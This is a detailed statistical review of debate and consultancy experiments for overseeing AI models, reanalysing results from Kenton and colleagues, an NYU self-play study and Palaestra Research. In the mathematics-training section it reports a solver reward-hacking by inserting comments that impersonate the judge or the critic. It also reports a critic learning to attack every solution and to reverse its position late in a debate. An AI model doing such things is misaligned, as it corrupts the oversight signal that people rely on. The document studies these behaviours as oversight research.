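In the corrected results, judges agreed with a lone consultant at least as often as with a protagonist who faced an opponent. On hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate overall in open consultancy than in open debate. On closed tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in both formats, while weaker judges were more accurate in open consultancy. On image tasks, accuracy was about equal in the two formats.

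Judges were slightly more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate when the expert chose the right answer, but much more accurate in open debate when it chose the wrong one. Kenton and colleagues report that judges in open consultancy were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right or wrong answer.

These findings are consistent because experts chose correctly on most questions: 88% of hidden-text questions, 84% of closed questions and 71% of image questions. An advantage on right choices therefore counts for much more in the average. For debate to match open consultancy overall, its advantage on wrong choices must be q/(1 − q) times consultancy's advantage on right ones, where q is the share of right choices. By this report's calculation, that factor is about 7.3 for hidden-text tasks, 5.3 for closed tasks and 2.4 for images.

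As an example with invented accuracies, suppose judges in open consultancy are right 95% of the time when the expert is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong, while judges in open debate are right 88% and 55% of the time in the same two cases.

| Share of right choices | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 86% | 84% |
| 84% | 83% | 83% |
| 71% | 73% | 78% |

Debate has a 35-point advantage when the expert chooses the wrong answer, and consultancy has a 7-point advantage when it chooses the right one. The two are therefore equal on average when the expert is right about 83% of the time. As experts get better, the average will increasingly favour consultancy, even if judges are no better at catching the consultant's mistakes.

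Someone who only wants correct answers from a reliable model should probably take the average seriously, and should also consider doing without a judge. A judge who accepted 95% of the consultant's answers, right or wrong, would score about 81% on the closed tasks, while accepting all of them would give 84%. Roger meant open consultancy to work this way after training, so the method can only be as accurate as the expert's own choices.

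The split matters more for training, because a judge who is equally convinced by right and wrong answers provides no training signal in favor of right ones. Kenton and colleagues warn that open consultancy could amplify the consultant's mistakes in this way, and think debate is less likely to. They also suggest a version of open debate in which both debaters choose their answers freely and may defend the same one. Palaestra Research tried this version in 2026.

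### How few questions were wrong choices

The advantage of debate on wrong choices is measured on the questions Gemini Pro 1.5 got wrong. The paper gives percentages instead of counts, but multiplying them by the number of questions gives about 46 wrong choices on hidden-text tasks, 102 on closed tasks and 37 on images. Because the percentages are rounded, the count could be 45 to 48 for hidden-text tasks and 100 to 105 for closed tasks. These counts assume that the open analysis included every question and that the expert gave one answer to each.

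The paper presents the accuracies on wrong choices only in charts, so the recalculated intervals below use a judge accuracy of 50%, where they are widest. The last column gives the minimum detectable effect for the difference between open debate and open consultancy, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between scores on the same question.

| Task type | Wrong choices | 95% interval for an accuracy of 50% | Minimum detectable effect |
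|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-text | About 46 | 36% to 64% | 21 points |
| Closed | About 102 | 40% to 60% | 14 points |
| Images | About 37 | 34% to 66% | 23 points |

Averaging over both answer orders would narrow these intervals somewhat. Clustering by task would widen them.

The direction of the finding is probably right where the charts show a large difference, because a gap as large as the 35 points in the invented example would be clear on every type of task. The size of the difference is much less certain. The paper's permutation tests cover the assigned conditions, and for wrong choices it gives a separate interval for each format but none for the difference between them.

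The paper also splits these results by task. Each hidden-text task has about 15 wrong choices on average and each closed task about 20, so an accuracy of 50% would have an interval of plus or minus 22 to 25 points. A reversal on one task would be unsurprising even if debate had a real advantage on all of them.

All four judges evaluated mistakes by the same expert, Gemini Pro 1.5, so their results are not four independent confirmations of the finding. In the corrected analysis, the set of wrong choices is the same for every judge, except on questions with images, which only one could judge. If the expert happened to make mistakes on questions where debate works unusually well, all the judges would show the same pattern. Testing another expert would be more informative than adding another judge because it would give a different set of mistakes.

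Under the same assumptions, an experiment would need about 196 wrong choices to detect a 10-point difference on them with 80% power. That takes about 1,600 questions if the expert is wrong 12% of the time, and about 3,900 if it is wrong 5%. Experimenters could avoid most of that work by asking the expert every question first, then running sessions on all the questions it gets wrong and only a sample of those it gets right. They would have to reweight the results to recover the overall average, and judges would again face an expert that is wrong far more often than it would be in practice.

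## Comparisons for debaters trained to win (2024 to 2026)

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but researchers in the experiments described so far only instructed models to argue. Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive by selecting their best arguments, without changing the models. A model rewarded for winning might learn to find better evidence or to use whatever arguments fool the judge.

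Several teams have since trained debaters. In the first of these experiments, debate scored 9 points above consultancy, but most of that lead disappeared when the judge read a one-sided case for each answer. In later experiments on mathematics, models trained through debate solved slightly more problems than models trained without a critic, though only a few training runs support that result.

### How the debaters and consultants learned

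For *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, a team at New York University (NYU) trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't see. They first fine-tuned it on transcripts from the 2023 NYU study and from Khan and colleagues so that it could argue and quote in the right format.

The model then debated itself. At each turn, one of the two debaters wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. The team scored a speech by how confident the judge ended up in that debater's side, averaged over the debates containing the speech. A variant of direct preference optimization (DPO) then trained the model to be more likely to write the higher-scoring speech of each pair. Each of two rounds of training added 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions. The reward came entirely from the judge's confidence,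 so training didn't require knowing the correct answers.

The consultants started from the same base model as the debaters and learned by the same method, but their reward came from a judge who read only one consultant. As in the 2023 study, the consultant defended the wrong answer half the time.

The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, accepted the consultant's answer 72% of the time before fine-tuning, although the consultant was right only half the time. To get a tougher baseline, the team fine-tuned the judge to predict human judges' verdicts and confidence on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts. They tested it on 433 questions, leaving out any whose story appeared in the training transcripts.

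### A case for each answer

In a debate, unlike in a consultancy, the judge reads a case for each answer, can compare the two cases directly, and sees each side reply to the other. The NYU team added two conditions that introduce these features one at a time.

In ensembled consultancy, the judge reads a consultancy for each answer separately, and the experimenters average the two results. A judge who is too trusting or too suspicious will be so both times, but the errors tend to cancel because the two consultancies argue for different answers. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together and gives one verdict. The consultants never see each other's arguments, so neither can reply to the other.

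The table also splits the questions by whether the fine-tuned model, before DPO, would have chosen the correct answer to defend.

| Condition | All questions | Model would choose correctly (66%) | Model would choose wrongly (34%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

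These accuracies are averages over checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. The gap between debate and double consultancy is 2 points in the rounded figures. Combining the more precise figures in the last two columns gives 76.8% for debate and 75.3% for double consultancy, a gap of about 1.5 points. Double consultancy closes roughly five sixths of the 9-point gap between debate and ordinary consultancy. Nearly all of the remaining gap comes from questions on which the model would have chosen the wrong answer, where debate is ahead by 3.7 points.

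The paper's text gives no confidence interval for the remaining gap. If each of the 433 questions had one verdict per condition, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two, the interval would be −2.6 to 5.5 points. The actual interval should be narrower because averaging over checkpoints removes some noise, but it probably still includes zero. It would exclude zero only if the per-question difference between conditions had a standard deviation below about 15 points. At 25 points, the interval would be −0.9 to 3.8. Confirming whether the actual interval includes zero would require the question-level data.

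### Replies or better preparation

Double consultancy was meant to isolate the effect of the two sides answering each other, but it doesn't quite do this because the debaters had also trained in debates, while the consultants had trained alone.

The NYU team separated these two differences with models trained for a single turn. Neither side can reply in a one-turn debate, so the judge sees the same format as in double consultancy, and only the experts' training differs. Judges were equally accurate with debate and consultancy models at the start of training. In the second half of training, they were more accurate with every debate checkpoint than with any consultancy checkpoint, and the differences were significant except against the final consultancy checkpoint. Judges were also about as accurate after one-turn debates as after two-turn debates, so letting debaters reply improved accuracy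 little.

The trained debaters may simply have supplied more evidence. Their speeches contained 96% more quoted words than the model's speeches before DPO. The consultants' speeches contained 70% fewer, though this trend was barely significant. In a trained consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in the first. Khan and colleagues had found that a model judge was more accurate when it saw quotations alone than when it saw quotations with arguments.

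If so, the advantage over double consultancy comes from training against an opponent. That is still a reason to train models this way, but it is not evidence that a judge benefits from watching one expert refute another. Experimenters could test this directly by using the same trained debaters and hiding each one's speeches from the other. Palaestra Research later ran a double-consultancy comparison on coding tasks.

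### What happened to the trend in the baselines

The NYU team's main claim is that judges became more accurate as the debaters became better at winning. The debater's win rate against other checkpoints rose from 31% before DPO to 67% at the end, and judge accuracy rose by 4 points. Consultants also became more persuasive, but judge accuracy did not improve with them.

In an earlier update, the same team had instead concluded that the interactive part of debate wasn't causing accuracy to rise with the experts' skill. Accuracy rose with skill by nearly the same amount in debate and in double consultancy, and overall accuracy was about equal (p = 0.38).

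The team went from one turn to two and also changed how they varied skill. The preliminary trend covered 16 skill levels, which combined four models with four settings for the number of candidate speeches to choose from. These were not 16 independent cases, because three of the four models shared a base model. The models also differed in size and training data. A more capable model will probably find better quotations in any format, so it isn't surprising that accuracy rose in the baselines too.

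The final trend instead follows the checkpoints of one debater and one consultant, which is a better way to study the effect of the training reward. The checkpoints appear in the charts, but their number isn't given in the text. More checkpoints from the same run would make the line smoother but wouldn't show whether a second run would produce the same trend. The separate one-turn models are the closest thing to a replication. With those models, accuracy rose with skill for debaters. It also rose for consultants, though not significantly. This is compatible with the preliminary update.

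A significant trend for debate and a nonsignificant one for consultancy don't establish that the two trends differ. Establishing that requires a test of the difference between the slopes, and the team reports none in the text.

The p-value reported for the 4-point rise, below one in a million, is too small to come from a simple test on one verdict per question. Four points on 433 questions is about 17 questions, and even if the trained debaters had corrected 17 verdicts and spoiled none, such a test would give p ≈ 0.000015. The reported test must therefore use more information, such as verdicts from several checkpoints. Repeated verdicts on the same question are not independent, and all of them concern the same trained model.

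The flat trend for consultants fits the earlier formulas for win rate and accuracy. The judge accepted 36% of the consultant's answers before DPO and about 50% afterwards, while accuracy stayed near 68%. By recalculation, acceptance rose by about 14 points for both kinds of answer, from about 54% to 68% for right answers and from about 18% to 32% for wrong ones. The judge in Fleming's rerun, by contrast, already accepted nearly every right answer. Whether a more persuasive consultant lowers accuracy therefore depends partly on how readily the judge accepts answers to begin with.

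### Training on mathematics

Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment changed both the task and the outcome measure. One copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash solves a competition-style mathematics problem, and another copy critiques the solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acts as the judge and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic receives the rest. Both copies learn from these rewards, while the judge stays fixed during training.

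The main baseline omits the critic and rewards the solver for convincing the same judge. The solver chooses its own answer, so this is open consultancy used for training, much as Roger had suggested. Another comparison rewards the solver for matching the known correct answers, which gives an approximate upper limit.

The main outcome is the solver's accuracy on held-out problems. Kenton and colleagues explain in a summary of the work that, after training, developers would keep only the solver's first response and discard the critic. Judge accuracy matters here only through its effect on what the solver learns.

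| Training method | Runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 3 | 72.6% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate's gain at peak accuracy was 2.1 points, which closed 45% of the gap to training on correct answers. After the peak, the solver trained without a critic kept gaining reward while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. Under debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak. This stability matters because a developer with no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

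The debate and baseline runs also differed in ways unrelated to the critic. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each training batch went to solving problems. Slower learning would delay reward hacking even without a critic. It can't easily explain the whole difference in results, because accuracy under debate had stopped rising by about 40% of the way through training, at a level above the baseline's best. Still, a lower learning rate can lead to a higher peak, and Kenton and colleagues describe no baseline runs at the lower rate.

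They also had to limit the length of the critic's responses before debate worked. In preliminary experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, and accuracy collapsed. In the successful runs, they asked the critic for at most 50, 100 or 150 words. The result therefore applies to debate with a suitable word limit, which would be harder to choose without an answer key.

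### When the judge gets worse and the solver improves

Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment with open models and easier problems. Qwen3-30B models proposed and criticized solutions, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B judged them. The researchers compared two debate formats with consultancy, in which the judge alone rewarded the solver, and with training on correct answers. They ran each method once, from a single random seed. As in the DeepMind experiment, the main outcome was the accuracy of the proposed solutions.

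With the weak judge, both debate formats performed between the solver-only baseline and training on correct answers. With a stronger judge, the methods' results were hard to tell apart. In the longer debate format, the weak judge became less accurate during training because the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language. In some debates, the critic first agreed with the solution, then called it incorrect in the final turn. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the solver kept improving.

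This is possible because the solver learns from differences in reward. Suppose 75% of solutions are correct. One judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 70% of wrong ones, and is right 75% of the time. Another accepts 30% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, and is right only 46% of the time. But the second judge's acceptance rate is 25 percentage points higher for correct solutions than for wrong ones, compared with 20 points for the first.

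For this reason, the DeepMind team measured the judge by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between the verdict and the truth:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and FN are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong solutions it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The two judges in the example score 0.24 and 0.25, although their accuracies are 29 points apart. A gain in solver accuracy therefore can't be read as a gain in judge accuracy, or compared directly with the NYU results.

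In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models in a debate format where one model breaks a claim into smaller claims and another estimates the probability that each is true. Training did not lead to truthful reasoning. They argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure, but experiments that start from a model with about a billion parameters can't show much about larger ones. Their untrained baseline also looks better than it should, because when the second model failed to give a valid probability, its error was recorded as zero, the same as for a perfect forecast.

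### Why training runs matter more than test questions

Two training runs with identical settings can produce different models, because chance affects the order of the problems and the responses the model tries. In debate, a critic that happens to find an effective trick early will use it more, which changes what the solver learns. Testing one trained model on more questions measures that model more precisely but can't show how another run would turn out.

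If σ is the standard deviation of true accuracy between runs, the standard error of the difference between two methods is approximately

√(σ²(1/k₁ + 1/k₂) + s₁²/k₁ + s₂²/k₂),

where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of runs, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors from testing a single run of each method. More test questions reduce s₁ and s₂ but have no effect on the first term.

Kenton and colleagues give a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak accuracy. The published interval limits imply sample sizes of about 6,600 solutions from debate runs and 9,600 from baseline runs. The calculation pools all the solutions for each method and treats them as independent. The team warns that the probability is too high because solutions to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together. Solutions from the same run are also dependent, and with roughly 1,650 solutions per debate run, even an intraclass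 correlation of 0.0005 gives a design effect of about 1.8.

The team found that the spread between debate runs was similar to the spread between baseline runs, but did not report its size. The recalculated intervals below show how the uncertainty in the 2.1-point gain depends on that spread. Each run counts as one observation, and the limits are wider than 1.96 standard errors because seven runs give a poor estimate of the spread.

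| Standard deviation of true accuracy between runs | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.2 to 4.0 points |
| 0.5 points | 0 to 4.2 points |
| 1 point | −0.6 to 4.8 points |
| 2 points | −2.3 to 6.5 points |

A two-sided permutation test on seven runs, four of them debate, cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level, regardless of the number of test problems. There are 35 ways to label four of the seven runs as debate, so even if every debate run beat every baseline run, the p-value would be 2/35, or about 0.057. With one run per method, as in the concurrent experiment, there are only two possible labellings, so the test can never find a significant difference.

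The peak comparison may also favour debate slightly. Kenton and colleagues chose the best checkpoint in each run and measured its accuracy on the same validation results, so random fluctuations can inflate the estimate. Debate stays near its peak for longer, which gives more chances for a high fluctuation. For example, if a debate run had ten independent checkpoints with equal true accuracy, the best would look about 1.6 percentage points too high, compared with about 0.7 for a baseline run with three. These checkpoint counts are invented, but the resulting 0.9-point bias would be a large part of a 2.1-point gain. Choosing the peak on half the validation problems and measuring accuracy on the other half would remove this bias.

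The baseline's accuracy fell after its peak while debate's did not, so the evidence that debate delays reward hacking doesn't depend on such a small difference. More runs would be the best use of additional money for testing the 2.1-point gain. If true accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, about eight runs of each method would give 80% power to detect the gain. The concurrent experiment's team put the cost of a run at about $250, so those sixteen runs would cost around $4,000 at that scale.

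## The same debates against stronger baselines (Palaestra Research, 2026)

A critic can help in training only by changing the judge's verdicts, which supply the reward. Elasky and colleagues, at Palaestra Research, measured those verdicts on coding problems and logic puzzles without training any models. Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points in three of five expert-judge pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two.

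Palaestra Research then reran one pairing with a simpler judge prompt and a stronger judge. Debate's gain over hearing only the proposer shrank from 14.0 points to 1.9 because judges who heard only the proposer did much better than before, while judges who saw a debate scored almost the same in every version.

### A critic who is free to agree

In each session, a model acting as the proposer writes a solution. A copy of the same model, acting as the critic, reads it and decides whether to agree. Both give two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The comparison condition is open consultancy, which has the same proposer but no critic. The judge sees the whole problem, so its difficulty comes from checking the solution rather than from missing information.

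In the earlier experiments, the two experts always defended different answers. Here, critics agreed with the proposer in 67% to 82% of sessions, a range recalculated from the published error rates. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post about the experiments that the team rewrote in June 2026, called the format "a scaffolded grader", and the team agreed that it is not adversarial. No one told these critics to defend a wrong verdict, so the results can't show how judges would cope with a critic trying to mislead them.

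The 976 coding problems come from CodeContests+, a set of programming-competition problems with hidden tests that determine whether a solution is correct. The 120 logic puzzles come from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must infer a rule from example grids and produce the exact output grid for a new case.

### Macro-F1 and accuracy

The main score is macro-F1. With TP, FN, FP and TN defined as for the Matthews correlation coefficient, each of the two possible verdicts has its own F1:

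F1 for "correct" = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 for "incorrect" = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two. The table shows it for one pairing on code, with Qwen3.5-122B as the expert and Qwen3.5-35B as the judge, both open models from Alibaba. The counts are recalculated from the published rates.

| Per 1,000 solutions | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, judge accepts | 702 | 703 |
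| Correct, judge rejects | 35 | 34 |
| Wrong, judge accepts | 160 | 87 |
| Wrong, judge rejects | 103 | 176 |
| Accuracy | 80.5% | 87.9% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

Debate hardly changed the verdicts on correct solutions, but the share of wrong solutions that the judge caught rose from 39% to 67%. Wrong solutions are about a quarter of the total, so this added 7 points to accuracy. Macro-F1 rose by nearly twice as much because it gives correct and wrong solutions equal weight.

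Elasky and colleagues prefer macro-F1 because a judge can score well on accuracy by defaulting to the more common verdict, and consultancy tends to make judges agree with the proposer. A judge who accepted every solution from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 would score 60.8% on accuracy but only 0.378 on macro-F1.

The same commenter worried that macro-F1 might favour debate because its verdicts are more evenly balanced. If half the solutions are correct, a judge who accepts half of them at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one who accepts 90% at random has about 0.40. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, describes the general pattern that a guessing judge gets the highest macro-F1 when its acceptance rate matches the share of solutions that are correct.

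The objection is right in principle but explains little of this result. The team calculated that judges who guessed at random, but accepted solutions at the rates seen in the table's pairing, would score 0.498 with debate and 0.487 with consultancy. That accounts for about 1 of the 14 points between the formats. The team also compared the formats by Youden's J, the share of correct solutions the judge accepts minus the share of wrong solutions the judge accepts, which is zero for any guessing judge. Debate was significantly better on this measure too, in every pairing where they had reported a benefit.

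Another drawback of macro-F1 is that it depends on the proportion of solutions that are correct. Opitz shows that balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones, doesn't depend on this proportion. It would have been a better choice for comparing gains on tasks of different difficulty.

### The five pairings

The table gives debate's gain over open consultancy in points, with 95% intervals. The team reported the accuracy gains in its reply to the commenter. The gpt-oss models are open models from OpenAI, and the Gemini models are from Google.

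| Expert and judge | Task | Macro-F1 gain | p | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | < 0.001 | 7.6 (5.2 to 9.7) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | < 0.001 | 10.8 (5.0 to 17.5) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 0.003 | 10.9 (4.2 to 17.6) |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 0.234 | 1.3 (−0.4 to 3.1) |
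| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 0.930 | 0.6 (−2.2 to 3.4) |

The intervals for macro-F1 come from a paired bootstrap. For the coding problems, a program samples 976 problems at random from the 976 with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. It calculates macro-F1 for both formats on that sample and subtracts one from the other. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. The bootstrap simulates running the experiment on a new set of problems, whereas the DeepMind team's permutation tests simulate the results if debate made no difference.

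Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or estimator is complicated. Macro-F1 is complicated enough to justify it, because it is calculated from ratios of totals rather than by averaging one score per problem.

Using the same problems for both formats narrows the interval around the gain. In the gpt-oss pairing, the debate and consultancy scores each have a standard error of about 1.5 points. If the two formats had used different problems, the gain would have a standard error of about 2.1 points and an interval of −2.7 to 5.5. With the same problems, the standard error is 1.2 points, and matching that with different problems would take about three times as many. The judge gave the same verdict in both formats on 92% of problems, and those verdicts largely cancel out of the difference. In the larger Qwen pairing, debate changed more verdicts, so matching the precision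 with different problems would take only about 1.6 times as many.

Collecting several verdicts on each problem can narrow a confidence interval further. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates noise due to the choice of questions from noise in a model's answers to the same question. On a test with 164 coding problems, two models that each solve about half would need to differ by 11 points to reach p < 0.05 without pairing, and by 8 points with it. Combining pairing with averaging over many answers to each problem lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. Elasky and colleagues have one verdict per problem in each format, so repeated verdicts could have helped most on the logic puzzles, which number only 120.

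The logic intervals are 17 and 20 points wide, compared with 7 for the larger Qwen pairing on code. The logic set has an eighth as many tasks, which should make its intervals about 2.9 times as wide, and they are 2.3 and 2.7 times as wide. By recalculation, the Gemini judge made 23 mistakes after consultancy and 10 after debate, and the Opus judge made 36 and 23, so each gain comes from only 13 fewer mistakes. Both pairings used the same puzzles. In the Gemini pairing, the proposer's solution to a puzzle sometimes differed between the two formats, which may account for a little of the change.

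### The baseline moves and debate does not

The original judge prompt for the coding problems instructed the judge to trace the code through an example and treat the proposer's defence as biased. It also required a concrete failing input to reject a solution, and advised accepting the solution when in doubt. Elasky and colleagues noticed that judges sometimes invented bugs. In one session, the proposer and critic correctly agreed that a solution worked, but the judge rejected it over an indexing error that the preceding line of code made impossible.

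They suspected that the prompt was encouraging this, so they removed all four instructions and had the judge decide every case again. They also replaced the judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the model that had written the solutions and speeches. The speeches stayed the same throughout.

| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
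| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 (4.5 to 10.3) |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 (0.8 to 5.8) |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 (−0.5 to 4.4) |

Debate scores stay within 1.4 points of each other, while consultancy scores rise by 12.8 points. The simpler prompt, meant to stop judges from overruling debaters who agreed, mostly helped judges who had heard no critic. The effects of the two changes also overlap, as the simpler prompt reduces the gain by 6.7 points with the smaller judge but only 1.4 with the larger one, which was already good at checking solutions alone.

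Elasky and colleagues think the original prompt led the smaller judge to overrule correct solutions, but that can explain only part of the difference. After consultancy with the original prompt, the judge rejected a correct solution on just 3.5% of problems. Without those mistakes, its macro-F1 would rise from about 0.70 to 0.73 by recalculation, well short of the 0.774 it reached with the simpler prompt. The judge must also have caught more wrong solutions with that prompt, perhaps because it lacked the instruction to accept when in doubt.

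The first interval, 10.5 to 17.8, excludes the gain of 7.3 that the same models produced with a different prompt. The bootstrap estimates how the gain would vary with other coding problems while the prompt stays fixed, so this isn't an error in the bootstrap. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. Wang lists the same work among studies of how much results vary with the prompt and the judge.

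The team treats 7.3 points as the better estimate for the smaller judge. In the last two rows, the judge is the same model as the experts rather than a weaker one, a case the DeepMind team had set aside. A developer could still use the stronger model as the judge, without a critic. That scores 0.805 to 0.820, only a few points below the 0.833 to 0.847 from debate with the weaker judge.

A simpler prompt doesn't help every judge, and it lowered gpt-oss's scores in every format, partly because gpt-oss more often failed to give its verdict in a readable form. Debate's effect went from a gain of 1.4 points to a loss of 1.6 (p = 0.27), so there was still no sign of a benefit. Elasky and colleagues did not rerun the logic puzzles with another prompt or judge, so the two gains there could be just as sensitive to the baseline.

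In another baseline, the judge saw only the solution. On code and logic, this baseline was within 5 points of consultancy. The June post adds competition mathematics, where the solution-only baseline was much harder to beat.

| Expert and judge, mathematics | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
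| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Debate gains 15.5, 6.4 and 3.4 points over consultancy in the three pairings. Against the solution alone, it gains 4.9 points in the first pairing and loses 0.4 and 5.0 in the other two. After reading transcripts, the team concluded that the proposer's defence had persuaded judges to accept wrong solutions. Some of debate's apparent benefit on mathematics therefore comes from the critic undoing harm caused by the consultant.

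### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose two requirements that together separate the three pairings that gained from the two that did not. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them.

The scores in the next table test the first part. The judge's score is for the solution alone, and the critic's score, recalculated from published rates, is for its decisions to agree or disagree.

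| Expert and judge | Critic | Judge alone | Critic's lead in points | Debate's gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.86 | 0.66 | 19 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.72 | 18 | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 12 | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.73 | 0.79 | −6 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.73 | 1 | −0.2 |

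The critic's lead separates the two groups, but five pairings are weak evidence for a rule. There are ten ways to pick three pairings out of five, so a measure with no connection to debate would rank these three highest one time in ten. The team also considered the judge's own ability to solve the problems, and how much better the expert is at checking solutions than at writing them, but neither predicted the split. With three measures that are unconnected to debate and independent of each other, the chance that at least one would fit is about 27%. Within the group that gained, the pairing with the smallest lead had the largest gain.

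The critic's lead over the judge and debate's gain over consultancy are also linked by arithmetic. A judge who does badly alone tends to do badly after consultancy, and these low scores make both differences larger. The rerun with different prompts and judges shows this, since both differences shrank as the judge improved. A better test would be to measure the critic's lead in new pairings and use it to predict debate's gains before running any debates.

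For the second part of the condition, the team had Claude Opus read samples of correct verdicts and label whether the judge had checked anything itself. In the three pairings that gained, judges checked in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the format. The gpt-oss judge checked in 82% of cases after consultancy but 31% after debate, and the smallest Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% to 53%.

In one gpt-oss session, for example, the proposed code printed 4 for an input of zero, where the right answer was 1. The critic raised that input but misstated what the code would print. The judge then wrongly claimed in a table that the code handled zero as a special case, and accepted the solution with 99% confidence. In a session with the larger Qwen models, by contrast, the critic argued that the code accepted some impossible inputs. The judge worked out the correct limit, built a test case that neither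 debater had mentioned, and rejected the solution.

No person has checked the labels. Each rate comes from 51 to 89 transcripts, so it is uncertain by 10 to 13 points either way. That uncertainty could explain the fall from 67% to 53%, but not the fall from 82% to 31%. In all five pairings, the two parts of the condition are either both met or both unmet, so the data can't show whether both are necessary.

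The June post concludes that judges are probably accepting the critic's verdict without checking it. With the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall (the share of solutions of a given kind that it classifies correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this difference would appear even with a careful judge, because critics, like the consultants in the DeepMind experiment, tend to be wrong on harder problems. The expert and judge also come from the same model family in every pairing and may share blind spots.

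### A second consultant and a single critique

A debate has more text and uses more computation than a consultancy, so the team also tested double consultancy on two of the coding pairings. Each consultant wrote and defended its own solution. With the larger Qwen models, macro-F1 rose from 0.695 with one consultant to 0.717 with two, a change of 2.1 points (−1.5 to 5.6). With the smaller models, it fell from 0.694 to 0.638, a change of −5.6 points (−9.2 to −2.2).

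In the NYU training experiment, double consultancy closed most of the gap to debate. Those consultants defended opposite answers, so each case gave the judge a reason to doubt the other. In this test, both consultants could write the same wrong solution, and neither had any reason to look for faults. The test rules out extra text as the explanation for the 14-point gain, but only on code. The comparison was also with single consultancy, not debate.

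The critic's first statement provided nearly all of debate's benefit. When judges saw only the solution and that statement, macro-F1 was 0.846 for the larger Qwen pairing, 0.896 for Gemini and 0.761 for Opus. After a full debate, the scores were 0.833, 0.906 and 0.773. The later speeches changed only one of the Gemini judge's 120 verdicts. For the larger Qwen pairing, a single critique costs about 2 cents per problem, compared with 6 cents for a full debate and 3.5 cents for consultancy. The NYU team had also found that a second turn added little. Elasky and colleagues limit the conclusion to verdicts on finished solutions, because the later speeches might still be useful in training.

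A developer could go further and use the critic's own verdict without a judge. In the three pairings that gained, the critic scored 0.86, 0.90 and 0.74, within about 3 points of the judge's score after a debate. A judge is still needed if the critic might be dishonest, but these experiments did not include dishonest critics.

### Correcting for several tests

If debate had no effect in any pairing, five independent tests at the 0.05 threshold would have a 23% chance of producing at least one significant result. The Holm correction keeps that chance at 5% or below. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/5 = 0.01, the second with 0.05/4 = 0.0125, the third with 0.05/3 ≈ 0.017, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It is less strict than using 0.01 for every test and gives the same protection against false positives.

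Two of the five p-values are below 0.001 and the third is 0.003, so those three gains pass. The fourth is 0.234, above its threshold of 0.025, so the procedure stops there.

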